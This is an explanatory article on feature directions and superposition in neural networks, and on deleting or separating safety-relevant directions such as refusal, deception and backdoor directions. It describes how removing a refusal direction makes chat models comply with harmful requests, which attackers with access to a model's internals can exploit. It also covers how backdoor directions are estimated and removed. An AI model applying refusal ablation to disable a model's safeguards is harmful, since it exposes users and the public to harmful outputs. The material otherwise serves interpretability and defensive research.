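# Separating or removing selected safety-relevant directions in a neural network while preserving the rest of its representation

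## Feature directions, overlap and three ways to make them orthogonal

For each input, every layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, which researchers call an activation, a representation or a latent vector. In a large language model the list may have a few thousand entries, so each activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many properties of the input seem to correspond to directions in that space, called feature directions. For instance, the activation for a harmful request tends to lie further along one direction than the activation for a harmless one.

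Researchers would like to monitor, strengthen or delete feature directions that matter for safety. But feature directions overlap, so editing one changes others as well. One response is to try to separate every feature from every other. A more modest approach is to select one or a few target directions and either remove them or separate them from the rest, leaving the overlap among the remaining features unchanged.

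All of this assumes that features are directions, a hypothesis with considerable support and some known exceptions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists exceptions found in language models, where some quantities vary along curved surfaces and some concepts span several dimensions.

### Measuring overlap

In a layer whose activation has two entries, feature A could have the direction a = (1, 0) and feature B the direction b = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. When B is present with strength 2 and A is absent, the activation is 2b = (1.2, 1.6).

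We read a feature off an activation by taking the inner product of the activation and the feature's direction, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. Reading B gives 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2, which is correct. Reading A gives 1 × 1.2 + 0 × 1.6 = 1.2, although A is absent. This error is called interference. It occurs because the inner product of the two directions is 0.6, so every unit of B adds 0.6 to the reading of A.

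Inner products grow with the length of the vectors, so comparisons between directions usually use cosine similarity, the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths. It ranges from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones. Doubling the length of b would double its inner product with a but leave the cosine at 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Two directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their cosine is 0, and then neither contributes to the reading of the other.

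When there are more than two features, the Gram matrix records the overlap between every pair. If the feature directions are the columns of a matrix W, the Gram matrix is G = WᵀW, and its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of directions i and j. For the two directions here, its rows are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). The diagonal entries are squared lengths and the off-diagonal entries are overlaps, so a target direction is orthogonal to all other features when its row and column are zero everywhere except on the diagonal.

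A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is only weak evidence that the feature directions overlap. Suppose two features lie exactly along the two axes, and we rotate both by 45 degrees. Each entry of the activation (each "neuron") now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and, as Shi and colleagues note, no information is lost. The Gram matrix shows whether the directions overlap, and rotation leaves it unchanged.

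### Superposition and the pentagon

A space of n dimensions has room for at most n directions that are all at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that language models have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words and fragments of words), and an unknown number of more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions.

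The standard demonstration comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who built a network small enough to draw on paper. The input x is a list of five numbers, each standing for one feature. A feature is zero with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W with two rows and five columns compresses the input to two numbers, h = Wx. The same matrix, transposed, expands them again:

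output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here b is a list of five constants called biases (not the direction b used above), and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts W and the biases to make the output as close as possible to the input, giving more weight to errors on important features. The columns of W are the feature directions, so researchers can inspect the whole geometry directly, whereas in a language model they have to estimate it.

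The learned directions depended on sparsity. When features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and did not represent the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it represented four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network represented only as many features as it had dimensions.

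When five feature directions of length 1 form a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.309, and directions two corners apart are separated by 144 degrees, with a cosine of −0.809. These cosines determine every readout, before the bias and the ReLU, when a given set of features is active at full strength.

| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
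|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only feature 1 is active, the readings for its inactive neighbours, features 2 and 5, are each 0.309. The ReLU sets negative readings to zero without changing the active feature's reading, but it leaves this small positive interference. A negative bias can remove the interference, but it also lowers the active feature's reading. Longer direction vectors can compensate for that. Elhage and colleagues found both the negative bias and the longer vectors in their trained pentagons.

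The last row is worse because features 1 and 3 are active together, yet the largest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. A better readout would not help, because the activation is identical to what feature 2 would produce alone at a strength of 0.618. Superposition is useful only because such co-activation is rare. If each of five independent features is active on a tenth of inputs, two or more are active together on about 8 per cent of inputs.

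In discussions of this subject, "dense representation" means an activation space with many features packed into shared dimensions. Elhage and colleagues use "dense" differently, to describe a feature that is active on many inputs. In their experiments, features were packed more tightly when they were active on fewer inputs.

Co-activation also influenced which features overlapped. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network with twenty features in ten dimensions. The features were in two bundles of ten, and all the features in a bundle switched on and off together. After training, features in the same bundle were almost at right angles to each other, and the overlap was between bundles. Features that never occurred together tended to end up opposite each other. If language models behave similarly, a target direction will overlap mostly with features that seldom share an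 input with it. Those features would receive little interference in ordinary use, but an edit that acts on every input could still affect them. However, Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Which directions count as safety-critical

A feature direction is safety-critical if moving a model's activation along it changes whether the model behaves safely, or if the activation's position along it indicates whether the model does.

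Refusal is the most studied case. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in several chat models that governs whether the model declines a request. Removing it makes the model comply with harmful instructions, and strengthening it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, computed directions for deception, sycophancy and awareness that the stakes are high in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used each one to detect and induce the behaviour. Harmful character traits can also have directions. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) examines an "evil" direction in a model with a backdoor, meaning the model was trained to change its behaviour when a hidden trigger appears in the input. When the trigger was present, activations moved sharply along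 this direction and the answers became correspondingly worse.

The backdoor can have its own direction. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) estimated one by comparing a model's average activation on responses to triggered prompts with its average on responses to ordinary prompts. This direction overlapped substantially with the directions that govern refusal, and most of the overlap lay outside the main refusal direction.

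A word such as "refusal" may cover several directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. In Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to orthogonal. Deleting the direction for safety refusals largely stopped refusals of harmful requests, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. The cosine of 0.6 in the worked example is therefore within the range found in practice, at least between related behaviours.

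### Three operations under one name

Researchers use "orthogonalise" for three operations with different purposes: deleting the target direction, retraining the network so that other features move away from it, and restricting an edit so that it avoids whatever needs protection.

Deletion subtracts from each activation x its component along the target direction r, a vector of length 1:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

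The result is orthogonal to r, so a readout along r always returns zero. In the two-dimensional example, deleting A's direction turns the activation (1.2, 1.6) into (0, 1.6). This removes A's false reading but also reduces the reading of B from 2 to 1.28, a loss of 36 per cent. The share lost is the square of the cosine between the two directions, so a cosine of 0.1 would mean a loss of only 1 per cent. The same subtraction works on weights. If a layer writes its output through a matrix M, replacing M with M − r(rᵀM) permanently stops that matrix from writing along r.

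Deletion is useful when the goal is to remove a behaviour entirely, such as a backdoor. Attackers can use it too, and *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way for anyone with access to a model's internals to switch off refusal. Deletion can also do considerable damage when many features are crowded into few dimensions. Deleting feature 1 from the pentagon collapses the plane to a line, on which features 2 and 3 point the same way with lengths of 0.951 and 0.588. They now differ only in size, so a weak feature 2 can be indistinguishable from a strong feature 3. A language model still has thousands of dimensions after losing one, and the damage there depends on which features lie close to the deleted direction.

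Retraining keeps the target direction and moves the others. In the example, B's direction would shift from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). Reading A would then return zero whenever only B is present, and deleting A later would leave B intact. The goal is to let a monitor read the feature, or an engineer adjust it, without affecting anything else. However, the network can then represent fewer features. In the pentagon's plane, only one line is at right angles to the target, and it can hold at most two other features, pointing in opposite directions, so two of the five must be dropped. The direct evidence for this reshaping comes from toy networks, where noise along the target direction during further training turns the other features away from it. Even a perfect right angle would not guarantee independence in a deep network. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that intervening on one direction can still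 affect another that is orthogonal to it, because later layers mix the two.

The remaining operation changes the edit and leaves the features where they are. Suppose an engineer wants to strengthen B by adding b to the activation, without altering the reading of A. Removing the component of b that lies along a gives (0, 0.8). Adding this vector leaves the reading of A unchanged and raises the reading of B by 0.64 instead of 1. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) includes a preliminary trial of this subtraction. One direction represents giving way to a user without good reason, and the other represents changing an answer for good reason. The aim is to suppress the first behavior without suppressing the second.

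An edit can protect a set of inputs instead of a direction. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned matrix to compute the vector it adds to each activation from the activation itself. A null-space constraint makes this vector almost zero for harmless prompts, while for malicious prompts the vector approximates the refusal direction. The edit can also be a training step. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) removes from each safety update the part that lies along directions important for general ability. All of these methods aim to limit side effects, but the features overlap as much afterwards as before, and the next edit needs its own protection.

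An edit can delete one direction while protecting others, and the backdoor case shows why it might need to. Kim and colleagues tested several versions of their edit on a copy of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, with a backdoor that made it insult the user. Deleting only the backdoor direction cut the attack's success rate to 5.5 per cent of triggered prompts, but the share of harmful responses to harmful requests rose by 14.01 percentage points. Also protecting the main refusal direction reduced that increase to 11.62 points. Their full method, which protects four refusal directions and corrects for drift from layer to layer, reduced the increase to 5.83 points and the attack's success rate to 3 per cent.

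These figures come from one attack on one model. Removing a target while protecting other behaviour is also harder when the two are close. When the backdoor's output was a refusal, the full method left attack success rates of 11.5 and 15.5 per cent on a model from the Qwen family, the highest recorded for that method. Kim and colleagues think this happened because the direction they had to delete largely coincided with the behaviour they were trying to keep.

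## Why separate only a few directions

A network with more features than dimensions cannot make all its feature directions orthogonal, which would let anyone read or delete one without affecting the rest. Attempts to come close usually reduce accuracy, take more computing power or lose some of the meaning that overlap carries. Separating one target from a handful of neighbouring directions is much less demanding, though it needs a new design for every new target, which full orthogonality would avoid.

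### How much overlap is unavoidable

Let n be the number of features and m the number of dimensions, and let every feature direction have length 1. When n is larger than m, the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974, gives the least possible overlap for the worst pair:

largest |cosine| ≥ √( (n − m) / (m(n − 1)) )

Shi and colleagues outline the proof, which uses the Gram matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to n, and so do its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes). At most m eigenvalues are nonzero because the directions lie in m dimensions. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when m eigenvalues each equal n/m, which gives n²/m. Subtracting n for the diagonal shows that the squares of the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries add up to at least n(n − m)/m. Their average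 square, and therefore their largest, is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)).

Five features in a plane must have a total squared overlap of at least 7.5. The regular pentagon reaches this minimum but distributes the overlap unevenly. Its worst pair has an overlap of 0.809, well above the Welch bound of 0.612.

At the scale of a language model, with m = 4,096 and n = 1,000,000, the bound is much smaller, about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of 89.1 degrees. Adding features hardly changes the bound, because it never exceeds 1/√m, which is 1/64 here.

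Even randomly chosen directions overlap fairly little. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives a formula for the largest overlap that a random direction has with any of the others. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, it averages about 0.078, or five times the Welch bound. Ten million directions would raise it only to about 0.085. This overlap depends far more on the width of the layer than on the number of features.

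Small overlaps can add up. If 64 features are active at full strength and each overlaps the target by 0.0156, they could in the worst case produce a false reading of about 1, as large as if the target were fully active. Errors of random sign would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.12. A monitor that reads one safety feature would benefit from eliminating this error.

Deleting a direction most affects its close neighbours. It removes a quarter of the reading of a neighbour at cosine 0.5, but only 0.024 per cent of the reading of one at the Welch bound. The refusal directions that Joad and colleagues measured typically have cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, at least 25 times the overlap that crowding alone requires.

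### The price of reserving a few dimensions

Suppose one target gets a dimension to itself. The other n − 1 features then share m − 1 dimensions, and the bound for them becomes

√( (n − m) / ((m − 1)(n − 2)) )

For the same million features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound rises from 0.015593 to 0.015595, an increase of about 0.012 per cent. If k targets each get their own dimension, orthogonal to one another and to everything else, the bound for the remaining features is

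√( (n − m) / ((m − k)(n − k − 1)) )

As long as k is small compared with m, the increase is roughly k/(2m).

| Dimensions reserved | Bound for the other features | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015593 | none |
| 1 | 0.015595 | 0.012% |
| 10 | 0.015612 | 0.12% |
| 100 | 0.01579 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.01794 | 15% |
| 2,048 | 0.02207 | 42% |

Reserving all 4,096 dimensions would leave no room for the other 995,904 features. In a plane, reserving even one dimension for one of the pentagon's five features raises the lower bound on the largest overlap between features from 0.612 for all five to 1 for the other four. This is why two-dimensional toy networks lose features when researchers clear a direction.

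This counting argument shows that a wide layer has room for a reserved direction, but not that training will produce such an arrangement. As Shi and colleagues point out, geometric bounds limit the possible arrangements without predicting which one a network learns. The Welch bound is also only a minimum, so the real increase in overlap could be larger. Random directions show the same proportional rise of 0.012 per cent when they lose one dimension, but a trained network does not start from random directions. Its later layers already depend on where the features are, so moving the features means adjusting those layers too.

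### What global separation costs

In toy models, removing superposition altogether is easy. Elhage and colleagues report that it takes only an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the hidden activations, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. But the network's error rises, because the penalty in effect eliminates features below a certain importance. They expected a large increase in error in language models, because these models store many rare features. One example they gave was people with a modest public presence, who probably come up less than once in a million tokens.

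They also noted that a small reduction in superposition should barely increase the loss. By the end of training, the amount of superposition should be the one that minimises the loss, and the loss curve is flat near a minimum. If the loss rises with the square of the change, a reduction one tenth as large raises it by one hundredth as much. This favours modest interventions, but it is a theoretical argument about the total amount of superposition. Forcing one chosen direction away from a close neighbour could greatly change those two features, even if it barely alters the total.

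*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives the clearest figures for a language model built to be untangled throughout. The team trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the team then looked for the smallest part of each model that could perform it, called a circuit. At the same overall loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models.

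But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. They also kept some superposition, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues thought such models would probably never come close to the efficiency of dense ones. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists the extra computing power as a drawback, along with the difficulty of keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

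*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an understandable role on their own, far more than in dense models. A milder form of sparsity may have smaller drawbacks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only the most active neurons in each feed-forward block pass on a signal. Most of its neurons respond to a single recognisable concept, and making the model moderately wider can offset the performance lost to extreme sparsity.

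Orthogonality constraints have harmed performance much less in the available tests, though they also achieve less. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) tests making rows of a model's weight matrices orthogonal during training. The strictest setting raised the loss on held-out web text in every run, by 0.004 to 0.005 from about 2.4. A weaker setting had no clear effect. However, making rows of weights orthogonal does not make the features orthogonal.

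Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, started with a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations in terms of a large dictionary of feature directions, and trained it further with a penalty on the squared inner products between those directions. They then froze the directions, inserted the autoencoder halfway through Google's Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. To test whether features had become easier to change separately, they swapped the feature for one first name with the feature for another in 3,960 trials. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9 per cent of the time with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2 per cent without the penalty. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not change significantly.

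This is the best evidence that broad separation can cause little loss of performance, but it has important limits. The dictionary has 65,536 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so the Welch bound rules out full orthogonality. The comparison model also had an autoencoder inserted, so the result measures the loss from the penalty but not from the insertion. Only the strongest penalty made the edited answers more similar to the originals than having no penalty did, and the two weaker ones made them less similar. The name of the person in a problem also has no bearing on the answer, so a feature that much of a model's behaviour depends on, such as harmfulness, would be a harder test.

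Researchers still have a good reason to want global separation. Elhage and colleagues hoped to list every feature in a model because a complete list would help researchers find dangers nobody had thought to look for. Selective separation can only deal with features someone has already named.

### When overlap carries meaning

Networks tolerate overlap between directions because they lack space, but overlap can also be useful. For example, storms usually come with rain. If the direction for "storm" overlaps the direction for "rain", a storm raises the reading for rain, which is usually correct. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this constructive interference and finds it in small networks trained on correlated features, including features drawn from real internet text. It is most common when dimensions are scarce or when training penalises large weights. In the toy network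 that Elhage and colleagues trained, by contrast, features that were active together became nearly orthogonal. The arrangement a network learns depends on its data and training objective.

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued that distributed representations are valuable because "they automatically give rise to generalizations", which would be lost if related concepts were orthogonal. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested this view on the vectors that language models assign to words before further processing. They computed directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, from pairs of opposites, and compared them with people's survey ratings of 301 words on the same scales.

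In the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, many pairs of scales had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. The cosine between two scales had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly people's ratings on those scales went together. The researchers then whitened the vectors, rescaling the space so that all directions were uncorrelated and had equal variance. The average match between the model's word positions and human ratings fell by about 20 per cent. Whitening therefore removed some information about the words.

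The same overlap causes side effects. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word's vector along one scale, the model's judgements of that word also changed on other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the scales. For example, moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also moved it toward "kind". Side effects averaged 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales in the smallest model. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that language models use the alignment between important features to encode how those features are related.

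This objection applies much less to a selective edit than to a global one. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and making every feature orthogonal to every other would affect nearly all of them. Separating one target direction from the rest affects at most 999,999 pairs and preserves whatever meaning the remaining pairs carry. The objection still applies to the target's relationships with its neighbours.

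*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes structural interference, where features share a subspace because their relationship matters, from incidental interference, where they overlap for no such reason. If a backdoor direction happens to overlap a feature for cookery, separating them should lose nothing of value. But if a direction for harmfulness overlaps one for poison, the overlap may help the model recognise unfamiliar requests about poison as dangerous, so separating them could make a monitor more precise but the model less cautious.

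Training a network more than once could help distinguish overlaps that carry meaning from those caused by crowding. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) compared pairs of toy networks that differed only in their random starting point and training samples. The useful connections between features agreed across the two networks, but those caused by crowding did not. An overlap that recurs in every training run therefore probably carries meaning. Retraining a large language model is seldom practical, but comparing its overlaps with human ratings, as Kozlowski and colleagues did, takes little compute.

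The experiments on whitening and on orthogonality penalties do not contradict each other. In the whitening experiment, the researchers changed how they read the word vectors without letting the model adapt, and measured the effect on word meanings. Miller's group, which used orthogonality penalties, let the model adapt and measured its performance on mathematics. Neither experiment shows how separating a safety feature from related features affects a model's judgement about harm.

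### What a sparse autoencoder changes

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder turns each activation into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the corresponding directions. The list can be much longer than the activation, so each feature can have its own entry.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows why this gives a cleaner reading. When only feature B, with direction (0.6, 0.8), was active, reading feature A along its own direction, (1, 0), gave 1.2 when it should have given 0. An encoder can read A with a different vector, (1, −0.75), which gives 1 for every unit of A and 0 for every unit of B.

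With more features than dimensions, no set of such vectors can be right for every feature at once. Shi and colleagues give the limit for n features that vary independently and equally in m dimensions. The best linear readout has a total squared error of n − m, compared with n if the activation is ignored. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that leaves 99.6 per cent of the error. A sparse autoencoder can do better because few features are active at a time, so it can represent the activation as a combination of a few features and set the rest to zero.

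None of this alters the model. A's direction still has a cosine of 0.6 with B's, and the next layer still applies its own weights to the original activation. Adding A's direction to the activation will therefore also affect any part of the model that reads along B's direction. Elhage and colleagues saw an advantage in leaving the model unchanged, since finding the features after training cannot harm its performance, but this also leaves in place whatever overlap the model learned.

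Overlap between features also remains in the connections between layers. Olah and colleagues explain that even with a perfect list of features, the weights that link features in one layer to features in the next include "interference weights", which exist only because the features share dimensions. These weights affect the output and may be one cause of adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that lead a model into error. Reducing the overlap itself requires changing the model, as Miller's group did when they fine-tuned Gemma around their frozen dictionary.

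Sparse autoencoders also detect features imperfectly, even on data that satisfies the method's assumptions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested them on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. The best autoencoder had an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. Simple linear classifiers, each trained on labelled examples of one feature, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. When the target is known in advance and labelled examples are available, searching directly for that feature may therefore work better than trying to list them all.

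## Finding the target direction

To find a target direction, researchers usually run the model on inputs that have a property and inputs that lack it, record the activations at one layer and one token, and look for the direction that distinguishes the two sets. Different methods for finding this direction can give quite different results for the same property. Editing along the wrong direction damages other information in the representation and leaves part of the target in place.

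### Four estimators

The simplest estimator is the difference in means. If μ₊ is the average activation over inputs with the property and μ₋ the average over inputs without it, then

d = μ₊ − μ₋ and r = d / ‖d‖

where ‖d‖ is the length of d, so that r has length 1. Anything equally common in both sets cancels out, which is why matched pairs work best. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs for each behaviour. Both members of a pair contain the same prompt in the same template, with the behaviour expressed in one and suppressed in the other. When there are no matched counterparts, a common fallback, described in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), is to subtract the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the examples with the property. This gives the same direction as a contrast with all the remaining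 examples, which may differ from the target set in many other ways.

A linear probe predicts the property from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and its weights form a vector. Probes suit monitoring, but the best vector for reading a feature can differ from the feature's own direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, feature A had direction (1, 0), feature B had direction (0.6, 0.8), and the vector (1, −0.75) read A without interference from B. That vector is 37 degrees from A's direction. Deleting the component along it turns A's activation into (0.36, 0.48). The probe then returns zero, but the next layer receives the activation that B would produce at a strength of 0.6, even though B is absent.

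The third estimator takes the difference δᵢ within each matched pair and finds the first principal component, the unit vector v that maximizes the sum of (δᵢ · v)². *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) includes every difference twice, once with its sign reversed, so the result does not depend on which member of a pair counts as positive. The drawback is that opposite topic differences cancel in a mean but not in a sum of squares. Suppose two pairs have differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), where the first entry is the target and the second is the topic. Their mean is (1, 0), which points along the target. But the squares add up to 2 along the target and 8 along the topic, so the first principal component points along the topic.

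*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compares several estimators by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to induce a behaviour. On Gemma-2-9B, a method closely related to the principal-component method scored below the difference in means on all four benchmarks, though by only half a point out of 100 on one of them. Principal components are more useful when a concept may need several directions.

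The fourth option is to use the latents of a sparse autoencoder, the entries in its list of feature strengths. Joad and colleagues ranked latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, then averaged the directions of the top ten. The result was unstable with fewer latents and noisy with more. Latents can also show which features make up a mean difference. However, Shi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can split one feature into several latents. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also describes steering with autoencoders as harder to evaluate, with no clear advantage in comparable settings.

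The choice of estimator affects how much two features seem to overlap. In a pilot on the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization* found an average cosine between its "empathetic" and "formal" directions of 0.53 with mean differences, 0.49 with a probe and 0.41 with principal components. Deleting one direction would therefore appear to reduce the reading along the other by 28 per cent using mean differences, but by 17 per cent using principal components. A lower cosine makes the target look easier to separate, but it does not make the estimate more accurate, so it is not a good reason to choose an estimator.

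For an edit, the difference in means over matched pairs is a sensible default.

### Predicting a property and using it

A model's activations contain much information that its later layers do not use. A probe can predict accurately from that information, so its accuracy does not show that the model uses the probe's direction.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why an ordinary probe tends to make this mistake. They describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated, so that the probe's weight on each component can be worked out separately:

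w = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n)

Here z is the activation's position along the component, f is the property to be predicted, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of regularisation, which penalises large weights. An ordinary least-squares probe has λ = 0. Suppose one component has variance 1 and a real covariance of 0.5 with the property, and another has variance 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that arose by chance. Without regularisation, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the irrelevant component. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01.

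As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances alone. For a binary property, the covariances point in the same direction as the difference in means, which explains why the simpler estimator avoids this problem.

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation along it and observe the output. Emneby and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B and the birth years of well-known people. They took a "base" prompt about one person and a "source" prompt about another, and replaced the base activation's component along a unit direction v with the source's:

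x′ = x_base + (v · x_source − v · x_base) v

If the model uses the component along v to determine birth years, its answer for the first person should move towards the second person's decade. The replacement value comes from a real input, so the edit is unlikely to push the activation far outside its normal range. For comparison, the team fitted another direction by directly optimising the result of this swap.

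| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Regularised probe | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Fitted to the swap | 0.689 | 6.4 |

Intervening with the probe that predicted best had no useful effect, since the error was 13.7 with or without the intervention. Too much regularisation reduced the effect again, so Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by how well the intervention works. They fitted and tested on the same prompts, and birth year is a much simpler property than harmfulness, but the result is strong evidence against selecting a direction by predictive accuracy.

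In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings. Deleting shared features changed up to 27 per cent of answers, against 6 per cent for features ranked highly only for probe alignment and 1 per cent for random ones. Some of that gap is expected because the shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. On held-out statements the gap narrowed, with 12.2 per cent of answers changing for shared features and 8.5 per cent for probe-only features.

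*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the parts of the representation that covered the objects affected the answer, even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes could easily read the count from the same parts, but changing them had little effect on the answer. Choosing the layer where a probe is most accurate can therefore mean editing too late to have much effect.

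An intervention test needs a control that uses random directions of the same size, and a check that the model still produces coherent answers. Even then, the test shows only that the direction affects the behaviour, so a direction that mixes the target with something else can pass.

### Contamination

If the two sets of inputs differ in topic or style as well as in the target property, the mean difference also includes that difference in topic or style. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for harmful questions and 0 for harmless ones, and the second is 1 for chemistry questions and 0 for others. If 90 per cent of the harmful set but only 10 per cent of the harmless set is about chemistry, the means are (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.1). Their difference is (1, 0.8), which is 39 degrees away from the harm direction, (1, 0). If both sets had the same share of chemistry questions, the mean difference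 would equal the harm direction.

| Question | Original activation | After deleting (1, 0.8) | After deleting (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, chemistry | (1, 1) | (−0.10, 0.12) | (0, 1) |
| Harmful, other subject | (1, 0) | (0.39, −0.49) | (0, 0) |
| Harmless, chemistry | (0, 1) | (−0.49, 0.61) | (0, 1) |

Deleting the contaminated direction removes 39 per cent of the chemistry from a harmless chemistry question and leaves 39 per cent of the harm in a harmful question about another topic. The harm and chemistry directions are orthogonal in this case, so the damage comes entirely from the choice of examples and not from superposition. Someone who measured a cosine of 0.62 between the estimated direction and the chemistry direction could easily mistake it for overlap between harm and chemistry in the model.

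Xenos and colleagues produced the same effect in a language model. For ten concepts, they estimated directions from two sets of examples, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90 per cent of its examples from one group of topics. Each estimate was the concept's mean minus the average of all the concepts' means. With the skewed set, the estimated direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score was 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, down from 0.565 with the natural mix. Subtracting the known topic direction from the estimate raised the score to 0.583, slightly above the natural mix.

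That repair requires someone to know what the contaminant is. The team's own method does not need topic labels. It looks for directions along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of the other concepts do, and keeps only the part of the mean difference that lies along them. The cosine with the topic fell to 0.071 and the score recovered to 0.543. (The covariance of the activations also has a use in erasing a concept, a separate step from estimating its direction.)

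A model's own answers can also contaminate a direction. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines directions computed by contrasting a model's successes with its failures. When the failures are concentrated in one class of question, the direction mostly represents a preference for one answer label. The first principal component had the same problem. Remedies include balancing successes and failures within each class, swapping the labels in the prompt templates, and removing the part of the direction that acts directly on the output words.

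A direction that isolates refusal for one kind of input may also pick up unrelated features in another. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) estimated refusal directions from text alone and applied them to models that also accept images, to make them refuse unsafe images. The steering amplified each activation's existing component along the refusal direction. Image inputs, safe or unsafe, shared a large visual component along that direction, so steering at one layer of Gemma 3 4B led the model to refuse 96.4 per cent of safe images.

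To correct this, the researchers fed the model randomly coloured images, which have visual structure but no meaning, and subtracted their average activation from each real image's activation. After this correction, which required no unsafe images, unsafe images aligned with refusal and safe ones with acceptance, and the separation improved in all three models they examined.

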